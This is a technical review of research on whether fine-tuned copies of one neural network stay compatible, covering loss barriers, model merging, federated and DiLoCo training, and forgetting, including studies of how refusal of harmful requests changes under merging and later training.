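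Crisostomi explains why adding task vectors can work. If each copy takes one gradient step on its whole dataset, the task vectors add up to the step that a single model would take on both datasets. After more steps, the two results differ by an amount that depends on the curvature and, to leading order, on the square of the learning rate. For example, suppose two copies with a single weight start at 0 and train with a learning rate of 0.1 on quadratic losses of curvature 2, one with its minimum at 1 and the other at 2. After one step, the copies are at 0.2 and 0.4, and a model trained on the sum of the two losses is at 0.6, the exact sum. After two steps, the copies are at 0.36 and 0.72, which add up to 1.08, while the joint model is at 0.96.

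This gradual growth is consistent with smooth divergence, but the proof applies only to training on the full dataset at a fixed learning rate, not to SGD or Adam. In fine-tuning runs on image tasks, the accumulated gradient after ten epochs still had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the first epoch's gradient (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

### How distance and curvature limit the barrier

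If the curvature of the loss is at most β in absolute value, distance limits how bad the average of two siblings can be:

L((w₁ + w₂)/2) − ½ · [L(w₁) + L(w₂)] ≤ (β/8) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

Song and Zheng use this bound to explain why a shared checkpoint matters. Siblings are usually closer together than independently trained networks, and halving the distance between two networks divides the bound by four. They also assume that both models have finished training, though the inequality holds without this assumption.

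The bound describes the worst case, in which the siblings differ entirely along the direction of strongest downward curvature. The two networks that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned on clip art were 178 apart and had no loss barrier between them. For the bound to guarantee a barrier below 0.1 at their midpoint, β would have to be below about 0.000025.

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, replace the worst case with the curvature that the siblings actually have. At the midpoint, their estimate is

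B ≈ (h/8) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

where h is the curvature along the line between the siblings, averaged over the two ends. They derive it by extending the bowl around each sibling to the midpoint, so both siblings must be at a minimum of the loss and the distance must be small. The earlier toy loss with wells at −1 and 1 shows the effect of a larger distance. Its wells have curvature 2 and are 2 apart, so the estimate is 1, but the real barrier is 0.25. For ResNet-20 siblings that split at different epochs, Singh and colleagues found that the estimates were in a "decent ballpark".

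Copies fine-tuned on different data violate the first assumption, because each is near the minimum of its own loss rather than the minimum of the loss on a common test. The average of their weights can therefore have a lower test loss than either copy. In the earlier example of two quadratic losses with curvature 2 and minima 0.5 apart, the loss on the combined data is lowest halfway between the two minima. The average of the copies is at that point, and each copy's loss is 0.0625 higher.

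### Different data with the same SGD noise

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf separated the effect of the data from that of SGD noise in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025). They split a training set into two halves, copied a randomly initialized network and trained one copy on each half. When both halves had the same mix of classes, they used the same random image alterations and the same sequence of classes for both copies, so only differences between the images could make the copies diverge.

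Training the copies on random halves of one dataset was often enough to create a loss barrier between them, even though the halves hardly differ overall. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, the barrier was 1.05, and accuracy fell by 43 points between the copies. With batches of 1,024, the barrier disappeared and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Lowering the learning rate tenfold had a similar effect on ResNet-22, reducing its barrier from 1.71 to 0.14. Adding ordinary SGD noise at the lower rate raised the barrier only to 0.15. Hepburn and colleagues therefore treat differences in data as another source of training noise, which large batches and low learning rates reduce.

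This remedy often failed when the halves differed systematically. In an unequal split, one copy got 20 per cent of the images from five classes and 80 per cent from the other five, and its sibling got the rest. The table shows results with batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Network and data | Equal classes: barrier | Equal classes: accuracy change (points) | Unequal classes: barrier | Unequal classes: accuracy change (points) |
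|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, MNIST | 0.00 | −0.1 | 1.90 | −72.8 |
| ResNet-22, MNIST | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.53 | −44.6 |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | −4.0 | 1.80 | −32.3 |
| ResNet-22, CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | −1.2 | 1.95 | −29.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | −1.2 | 0.00 | +1.6 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | −24.6 | 0.29 | −27.6 |

The unequal split also changed the order of the data, but the ResNets in the equal columns had different SGD noise too, so noise alone does not explain the new barriers. A likely reason is that larger batches average out chance differences between two gradients but not a constant difference. VGG-11 was unaffected, so the architecture also matters.

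The third kind of shift was in how the images were made. Copies of a VGG-like network learned to classify land from satellite images taken at different wavelengths. The loss barriers were near zero, but precision still dropped by up to 15 per cent between the copies, with larger drops when the wavelengths were farther apart. So a low loss barrier does not guarantee that the average of the copies works well.

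All these networks started from random weights, so forks of a pretrained assistant should be more stable. But the results show that copies can diverge when their training data consistently differs in subject matter, even if ordinary noise would not separate them.

### Language models trained for longer and longer

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned copies of pretrained Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. At each size, they trained one copy on each of five subjects (mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual text and safety), with 10,000 examples per subject. For every copy they found T*, the step at which its loss on unseen examples from its own subject was lowest. They saved eight checkpoints of each copy from 0.25 to 5 times T*, well into overfitting, and merged the five copies at each stage.

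The average barrier between two copies rose steadily but stayed below 0.35 even at 5 times T*. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.35 multiplies perplexity by about 1.4. By the end, the copies were no longer linearly connected in the strict sense, though they had not separated completely.

Plain averages of all five copies lost much more accuracy. Their accuracy on the four subjects other than safety was highest early in training and had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points on average by 5 times T*. The 4-billion model's mathematics score fell from 64.8 per cent at 0.25 times T* to 20.3 per cent at the end.

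Kozodoi and colleagues attribute the fall to interference between the copies' changes. Overfitting may also have damaged the individual copies, and low barriers between pairs of copies do not guarantee that the average of all five will perform well. The fall is not explained by averaging keeping only a fifth of each copy's changes, since that alone would move the score back towards the original model's 61.6 per cent.

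Methods that filter out conflicting changes gave the opposite trend. One of them, TIES, discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, averages only the changes that share the majority's sign. With TIES, the 4-billion model's mathematics score rose from 60.3 per cent at 0.25 times T* to 66.7 per cent at 3 times T*. The overtrained copies therefore still contained changes that could be combined. The merged 4-billion models' rates of refusing harmful requests followed a similar pattern:

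| Merging method | 0.25 × T* | T* | 3 × T* | 5 × T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Sum of task vectors, scaled | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |

These copies differed only in their adapters, which can change each weight matrix in just 16 independent directions. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that this restriction kept the copies in one basin, but they did not fully fine-tune any copies for comparison. They also tested only one model family, and their learning rate never decayed, which may have made the overfitting worse.

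*Less is More* (Horoi, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2025) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in smaller and older models. Copies of CLIP, an image model, were trained on eight tasks for up to 2,048 steps. With full fine-tuning, the accuracy of TIES merges peaked at 75.8 per cent after 256 steps and ended at 73.8. With adapters of rank 8 (half the rank in the Qwen experiment), the accuracy of TIES merges peaked at 66.9 per cent after 128 steps and fell to 50.7. Plain averages of adapters also got worse, from 65.4 to 60.3 per cent, while plain averages of fully fine-tuned models were most accurate after all 2,048 steps. Accuracy fell less with adapters of higher rank.

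In these experiments, restricting the changes made siblings harder to combine, which counts against the idea that low rank keeps them compatible. But Horoi and colleagues measured the accuracy of merged models rather than barriers, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other on this point. They disagree about whether longer training helps TIES, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest their larger models and higher-rank adapters as possible reasons.

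Horoi and colleagues attribute the harm from long training to difficult examples. The hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the loss during most of training, so the models mainly memorised these examples in the later steps. Merging often undid this learning. The hardest 30 per cent of examples made up over half of those that the separate models classified correctly but the merged model did not. However, leaving the difficult examples out of training made the merged models worse.

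### What predicts whether siblings stay compatible

The distance that further training moves a model's weights is one predictor of stability, and it can vary widely with the kind of training. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared released language models with their base models. Instruction-tuned versions differed from their bases by 0.6 to 16 per cent of the size of the base weights. Versions of Qwen2.5 that had gone through long further pretraining on code or mathematics differed by at least 30 per cent.

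Wang then blended each version with its base and found no barrier for four of the five instruction-tuned models. For the code and mathematics versions of the 1.5-billion model, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8, enough to ruin a language model. Part of this rise may come from the method, since Wang describes blending the models' internal blocks, which may not fit input and output layers taken from the other model. Because each version was compared with its base, the results are only indirect evidence about blending two versions of the same base. But they suggest that months of full training could take assistants well outside the range of the adapter experiments.

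The learning rate affects compatibility in two ways. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine it with the batch size b and the momentum μ (which sets how much of the previous steps carries over into the next) in a single noise scale:

S = η / (b · (1 − μ))

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging two siblings improved accuracy over the siblings themselves by a median of 0.2 points at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1.2 points at 0.2, although single models were about equally accurate at both learning rates. The gain shrank again with still more noise.

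Hepburn and colleagues, by contrast, got the lowest barriers at low learning rates. Both results make sense if copies trained at low rates stay so close that averaging them is safe but brings little benefit. For CLIP models fine-tuned on two different sets of satellite images, a moderate learning rate of 0.00003 gave the best merged model, and models trained at 0.0001 were the least compatible with others.

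Conflict between the tasks also affects how well fine-tuned copies merge. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, looked for measurements that predict how well two models merge under five methods. The best predictors varied with the method and the architecture, but gradient alignment between the two models was the most consistent. This fits the role of gradient disagreement in the recursion for the gap between two copies. *Will it Merge?* (2026) adds that fine-tuned models merge better when the base model already knew more about the task. An assistant that already knows tax law, for example, may need smaller changes to serve the lawyer, but the study does not establish that this is why such models merge better.

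Larger models seem to tolerate more separate training. In the Qwen experiment, plain averages of the 0.8-billion-parameter copies had lost essentially all their mathematical ability by 3 times T*, while averages of the 4-billion-parameter copies declined most slowly. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise lists the large number of weights among the reasons fine-tuned language models tend to connect, but warns that this does not make every merge safe.

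### Siblings that average well may still behave differently

Siblings in one basin can give different answers, so a good average does not show that they behave alike. This is clearest in the kernel regime, where outputs are linear in the weights, so averaging two siblings' weights also averages their outputs. Suppose two siblings classify an expense as deductible or not, and a positive score means yes. One gives a score of 3 and the other −3, so each assigns about 95 per cent probability to its own answer. If the correct answer is yes, their losses are 0.05 and 3.05, with a mean of 1.55. The averaged model has a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69, so there is no barrier even though the siblings give opposite answers. The usual losses are convex in the weights in this regime, so disagreement of any size cannot produce a barrier.

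Experiments also show that the two properties can vary separately. In the ResNet-18 runs of Zhang, Theus and colleagues, higher learning rates made averaging more beneficial but made the siblings' internal representations less alike, as measured by CKA. The average appears to gain from features that only one of the siblings has. Kozodoi and colleagues found that their copies' predictions differed more and more after T*, while the barriers between them remained moderate.

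Networks from one basin behave more alike than other networks, as in Fort and colleagues' experiments. Hepburn and colleagues compared pairs from one basin with pairs trained from different starting weights. For ResNet-22 on CIFAR-10, both networks gave the same wrong answer in about 20 per cent of comparisons within a basin, and in about 10 per cent when the starting weights differed. But the networks within a basin included blends of the same two siblings, which would tend to repeat those siblings' mistakes, so the 20 per cent figure probably overstates how alike two separately trained siblings are.

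## Copies trained apart and repeatedly averaged

Engineers often train copies of one network apart on different data and then average them. They do this to keep private data on people's devices, or to train across computers with slow connections, but each round is also a test of short-lived forks. The best-known method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. It repeats four steps:

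1. A server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices, called clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a set number of passes.
3. The clients send their new weights back, but not their data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the result.

The average is useful only if the copies are still compatible at the end of a round. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two small networks for 240 steps, each on its own 600 MNIST digits. The average was very poor when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network. MNIST is an easy case, though. In the splitting experiments of Frankle and colleagues, only the MNIST network had siblings that stayed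 connected without any shared training.

### Client drift

During local training, each copy moves towards the best weights for its own data, which may differ from the best weights for all the copies' data combined. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) analyses this effect, known as client drift.

Suppose two clients share a model with one weight. One client's loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0, and the other's has curvature 3 and its minimum at 1. The sum of the losses is lowest at 0.75, and the model settles there if the clients average after every step. If each client trains to its own minimum before averaging, the average is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and ten local steps per round, the model settles at about 0.60. This example has no randomness, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove more generally that drift can slow federated averaging even when every client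 takes part and uses its full dataset at each step.

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a standard bound on how far one copy can be from the average of all copies during a round:

E‖wᵢ − w̄‖² ≤ 18τ²η²ζ² + 4τη²σ²

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of client i's copy, w̄ is the average of all the copies' weights at the same step, and E is the expected value over the random choice of examples. τ is the number of local steps per round, and η is the learning rate. ζ is the largest possible difference between one client's gradient and the average gradient, and σ² is the largest variance of the mini-batch noise. The proof assumes that every client's loss is convex with curvature at most L, and that η is at most 1/(4L).

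Taking square roots gives the growth of the distance itself. When the number of steps doubles, the part due to different data, which is proportional to τηζ, also doubles, while the part due to noise, which is proportional to √τ·ησ, grows by only 41 per cent. These are the same growth rates as in the flat direction of the earlier recursion. Over 500 steps, a consistent difference in gradients only about 2 per cent as large as the noise (ζ = 0.02σ) contributes as much to the bound as the noise does. If one copy learns from a tax lawyer and another from a school, the difference in data would probably soon matter far more than the order of the examples.

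The bound assumes convex losses, which have no ridges that could separate nearby copies, so it cannot rule out chaotic divergence in neural networks. It also covers plain SGD but not AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, corrects for drift by changing each local step to

w ← w − η · (g − cᵢ + c)

where g is the client's current gradient, cᵢ is an estimate of that client's usual gradient and c is the average of these estimates over all clients. The correction replaces most of what is particular to the client's data with what the clients have in common. That helps when the goal is one shared model, but it would defeat the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to adapt to its own customer.

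### Five hundred steps apart

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, applied a version of federated averaging to language-model pretraining, so that distant computing clusters could work on one model. Each of k copies trains with AdamW for H steps. The server then averages the changes,

Δ = (1/k) · Σᵢ (w − wᵢ)

where w is the weights at the start of the round. It treats Δ as a gradient and takes one step, with momentum from earlier rounds. With the chosen settings (a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9), a change that recurs in every round eventually counts about sevenfold. Plain averaging performed poorly in comparison.

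In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight copies then trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. To give the copies different data, the researchers sorted a large collection of web text into eight clusters using a pretrained model's internal representations.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| One copy, ordinary training | 16.23 |
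| Ordinary training with batches eight times larger | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, averaged every 500 steps, random split of the text | 15.08 |
| Eight copies, averaged every 500 steps, different clusters of text | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training with eight times as many steps | 14.72 |

Giving the copies different text did not make the final model worse. With 64 copies, the two ways of dividing the text also gave nearly equal results, 14.95 and 14.96. But one eighth of a general web collection is far more varied than one customer's conversations.

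Quality fell slowly as the copies spent longer apart. Averaging every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9 per cent higher than averaging every 50. Douillard and colleagues also simulated network failures by giving each copy a 50 per cent chance of missing each average. A copy that missed one kept training from its own weights, so after any successful average it had a one-in-eight chance of training alone for at least 2,000 steps. Perplexity occasionally spiked, but it ended only 2.1 per cent higher than with perfect communication.

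The method also worked from random starting weights, though perplexity was about 0.1 higher. This is surprising because image classifiers that split at the start usually end up with large barriers between them. Repeated averaging may have brought the copies back together before they had time to move into separate basins.

The copies did not stay close by all learning the same thing. When their data differed, the length of the averaged change was proportional to 1/√k. For k changes of equal length with an average cosine similarity of s, the average has a length of

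√( (1 + (k − 1)·s) / k )

times that of a single change, so a length of 1/√k implies that s is close to zero. The copies had therefore moved in nearly unrelated directions. Douillard and colleagues suggest that late in training each copy settles into "a different nearby loss basin", but they did not measure barriers. Since combining the copies kept improving the model, any barriers between them were probably small.

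After averaging, the copies still differed in their optimiser state, which each copy kept from round to round. Liu and colleagues found that a small difference in this state alone can separate two copies. In DiLoCo, sharing the optimiser state as well brought no significant improvement.

### Larger models and longer intervals

*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reproduced the method with eight copies and 500 local steps, and also ran it across computers in three countries. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, mostly averaging every 30 steps.

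Even a single copy trained this way did better than ordinary training, because of the extra momentum step. The cost of splitting the work is therefore clearest in a comparison with one copy. This table shows how much higher the final loss was with more copies, calculated from the published losses:

| Number of weights | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
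| 335 million | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | – |
| 10 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | – |

Splitting training across copies hurt larger models less. When Charles and colleagues varied the interval between averages up to 300 steps, the loss also rose more slowly with the interval in larger models. Earlier merging experiments also found that larger models tolerated more separate training. But the copies in the Charles study trained on separate portions of the same kind of web text, so the study does not show how size affects copies trained on systematically different data.

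The distance between the copies accounts for only part of the decline in quality. Charles and colleagues divided each batch equally among the copies. The best total batch size grew less than proportionally with the number of copies, so each copy worked with a smaller batch when there were more of them. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes the decline partly to these smaller batches, which give each copy's optimiser less data for estimating its running averages.

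Some newer experiments found less favourable results with longer intervals between averaging. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a language model trained using DiLoCo with two copies had 3.6 per cent higher perplexity than one trained ordinarily when the interval was 128 steps, and 6.6 per cent higher at 512. With four copies, perplexity was 2.3 per cent lower at 128 steps and 5.5 per cent higher at 512. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies diverge further over longer intervals, so their average change is a poorer substitute for the change that closely synchronised training would make.

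The best interval between averages may also change during training. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts it as training proceeds. Compared with DiLoCo, this reduced the number of averages by 27 per cent in pretraining and 24.6 per cent in fine-tuning, without hurting performance. The paper leaves the effects of longer intervals for future work.

None of these experiments showed a sharp limit beyond which averaging fails, but the longest planned interval was 2,000 steps.

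### How averaging hides divergence

The original DiLoCo experiment lasted 64,000 steps after the split, but its copies normally trained apart for only 500 steps at a time before averaging made their weights identical again. The experiment therefore shows that copies tolerate many separations of 500 steps, but not whether they would tolerate a single separation of 64,000 steps.

Regular averaging could hide exponential growth. On the ridge in the earlier example, the gap between two copies grows by 20 per cent per step, so a gap of one millionth reaches only about 0.009 after 50 steps. Copies averaged every 50 steps would look stable, although without averaging they would be about 1 apart after 76 steps. Success at one averaging interval is therefore weak evidence about much longer ones. The usual measure, the loss of the combined model on general text, also doesn't show whether the separate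 copies gave the same answers before averaging.

The company with the thousand assistants could use averaging to keep them together. If it averaged them fully every night, each customer would start the next day with the same assistant, and the lawyer's copy would lose most of what it had learned about the lawyer. A gentler option is to move each copy only a fraction p of the way towards the average. If two copies separate by a further D each day, their gap d changes according to

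d ← (1 − p) · (d + D)

and settles at D·(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.5, the remaining gap is one day's worth of separation, and with p = 0.1 it is nine days' worth. But if the gap instead multiplies by r each day, partial averaging controls it only when r·(1 − p) is less than 1. With p = 0.5, a gap that triples every day would still grow by half.

This is a calculation for a simplified case, not a measurement, but engineers already use inexact averaging for other reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that when all copies must wait for each other, one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. *NoLoCo* (2025) averages only within small groups of copies, and needed a modified momentum rule to stop the copies' weights from diverging. It trained models with up to 6.8 billion weights this way, converging up to 4 per cent faster than DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip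 DiLoCo* (2026) also replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing that keeps the disagreement between copies low.

### Keeping only part of each update

A single assistant can also limit how much it changes, without exchanging weights with other copies. *Task Vector Descent* tests this on a model that trains on one source of data at a time, such as legal texts or computer code. After L consecutive batches from one source, the model keeps only a fraction λ of the resulting change in its weights and optimiser state, then moves on to the next source. Keeping only part of the change is equivalent to averaging the trained model with its earlier checkpoint.

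For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights trained on ten kinds of text, the best λ at L = 512 was 0.6. With this setting, the model's predictions improved by 0.463 bits per token, averaged over all ten kinds and the whole run, compared with 0.386 when it kept every change in full. Lowering the learning rate to 0.6 times its usual value instead gave an improvement of 0.412, so smaller steps alone do not explain the benefit. When the source changed after every batch, keeping the full change worked best.

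The same approach helped in several kinds of fine-tuning. A model with 3 billion weights learned four types of puzzle from worked solutions, 32 examples of one type at a time. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in four attempts rose by 41.5 percentage points with λ = 0.4, and by 30.4 points with λ = 1. In another test, a model learned the style preferences of six simulated users, whose preferences sometimes conflicted (one wanted opening praise and another disliked it). The best λ was 0.4 when the model switched users every 4 interactions, and 0.2 when it switched every 8 or 16.

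These results concern how well one model keeps what it learned from other sources, so they do not show that separate assistants would stay alike. The earlier example of two quadratic losses suggests that the assistants might drift apart. In that example, the copies' minima are 0.5 apart, and ten full steps separate the copies by about 0.45. If each copy keeps only 0.4 of its change from each round of ten steps, the copies are 0.18 apart after one round and about 0.49 apart after ten. Keeping only part of each update delays the separation but doesn't prevent it when each copy continues to learn from its own customer.

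Blending a model with its earlier checkpoint also stops working if the two are too far apart. *Task Vector Descent* fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics for up to 20,000 steps and found no pronounced drop in accuracy on the line back to the original. But blending failed between the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, its programming version, which had about 5.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining. The two models solved 63.4 and 68.8 per cent of a set of programming problems respectively, while a blend 40 per cent of the way from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 18.2 per cent. On general knowledge and reasoning, the blend scored 43.8, compared with 68.8 and 65.1 for the two models. This agrees with the large barriers that Wang found between smaller versions of these models.

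## Long training sequences and the loss of shared knowledge and dispositions

Siblings start with the same knowledge and dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Further training teaches each sibling something different, but it can also erase some of what they share. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Two siblings that each forget a lot can still be alike if they forget the same things.

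### How new training damages old abilities

A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the new task's loss, g_new. If g_old is the gradient of the loss on something the model already does well, the step changes that old loss by about

−η · (g_old · g_new)

Gradient interference occurs when the gradients of the old and new losses point in opposing directions, so their dot product is negative and a training step on the new loss raises the old one. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, g_old = (2, 1) and g_new = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and the old loss rises by about 0.1. If g_new is (1, −2) instead, the gradients are perpendicular and the step leaves the old loss almost unchanged.

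A finished model is usually near a minimum of its old loss, where g_old is close to zero. The damage then comes from curvature. A change Δw in the weights raises the old loss by about

½ · Δwᵀ H Δw

where H is the Hessian of the old loss. In a direction with curvature 2, moving by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.01 and moving by 0.5 raises it by 0.25. In a flat direction, neither movement does any harm. The distance the weights travel is therefore a poor guide to how much a model forgets.

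In practice, researchers measure forgetting as a loss of accuracy:

F = accuracy before the new training − accuracy after it

Suppose the lawyer's copy and the school's copy both answer 100 general questions correctly when they split, and each answers only 80 correctly a year later, a loss of 20 points. The number of questions that only one copy answers correctly could then be anywhere from 0, if both miss the same 20, to 40, if they miss entirely different ones. If their losses are unrelated, it is about 32. Most studies of forgetting compare a trained model with its starting point, so they measure F but not how much the two copies' losses overlap.

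### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers written by someone else. Reinforcement learning is "on-policy", because the model trains on its own attempts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on models with up to 8 billion weights. For supervised training they used correct answers from a larger model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several attempts at each question against each other. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the others, along with mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the rest, in percentage points:

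| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
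| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. A simpler reinforcement algorithm produced less learning but similarly little forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Supervised training on the model's own answers also caused little forgetting if the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, but it caused more if the model wrote them all before training began.

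Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a language model with 3 billion weights and in a robot controller, and looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting under both kinds of training. The best one was the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

E[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

The most thorough test used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and then to tell even digits from odd ones. The network could answer with any even digit when shown an even one, so many different output patterns were correct. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

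A small example shows why on-policy training keeps the divergence low. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a wrong answer, 0.3 to a correct answer in one wording and 0.1 to a correct answer in another. If it samples answers and learns only from the correct ones, its target is 0.75 for the first wording and 0.25 for the second. This target has a KL divergence of about 0.92 from the original model, the lowest of any distribution that is always correct. A teacher that always uses the rarer wording would pull the model to a divergence of 2.30. (These figures use KL(π‖π₀), the reverse of the direction that best predicted forgetting.) Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the small network with supervised learning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

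Siblings that learn the same task by reinforcement might therefore end up close together, because both tend toward the nearest correct solution, while siblings with different teachers could end up far apart. But the experiment compared each model only with its starting point, not with a sibling.

### Challenges to the KL law and to the advantage of reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues report that the KL law did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models learning new facts. More divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation was based on only six models.

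Models trained with reinforcement learning also forget when the sequence of tasks is longer. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in turn: medical pictures, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, visual puzzles, and financial charts. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, the model's average score across the tasks was 70.1 per cent when each was tested right after training, but 55.9 per cent at the end of the sequence. With supervised training, the average fell further, from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues argue that the tasks in earlier studies were easy to retain because the models had probably met them in pretraining.

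Supervised fine-tuning may forget less than these comparisons suggest. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower than the other on the new task and 9.27 points higher on a broad set of older abilities. They also repeated the case where Chen and colleagues had seen supervised fine-tuning cause the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With other settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but in their runs it did not reach the same performance on the new task.

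Joshi and colleagues compared supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model learns on its own answers from a second copy of itself that is given the correct solution. Self-distillation kept an advantage in one of their three main tasks, answering questions from the US bar exam. With at most 3 points of forgetting allowed, it gained 18.5 points on that task, while supervised training gained 7.3. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that forgetting also depends on the teacher. A Gemma model forgot more widely than a Qwen model when both learned from a larger Qwen model's answers.

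Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematical solutions or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Most abilities rose and fell together across training settings, so siblings may often lose the same broad kinds of ability, even if they fail on different questions. The company would have to run its old tests to notice the loss, because neither the distance the weights moved nor the training loss distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

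### Siblings that match until the next stage of training

Even siblings that pass the same tests equally well can differ in how much they lose later. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a checkpoint of the language model OLMo-2-1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and gave each another 500 million tokens from a different source:

- ordinary educational web text
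- web text chosen by a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text.

All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, they performed similarly on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The web branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2 per cent.

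The next stage was direct preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of answers, again identical for every branch. It was meant to make the models more helpful, but it also weakened refusal. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three random seeds, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The difference was largest on XSTest, where the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points.

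Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, and when they repeated the preference experiment with another model, Pythia-1B:

| Later training, identical for both branches | Refusal lost by web branch (points) | Refusal lost by safety branch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
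| Reinforcement learning: number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Preference training, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The two OLMo branches learned the arithmetic equally well, reaching, for example, 59.4 and 58.7 per cent accuracy on greatest common divisors. In the one pair that Lu and colleagues measured, preference training also moved both branches' weights by almost the same amount, about 0.17 per cent of their size. The safety branch therefore didn't keep its refusals by changing less overall.

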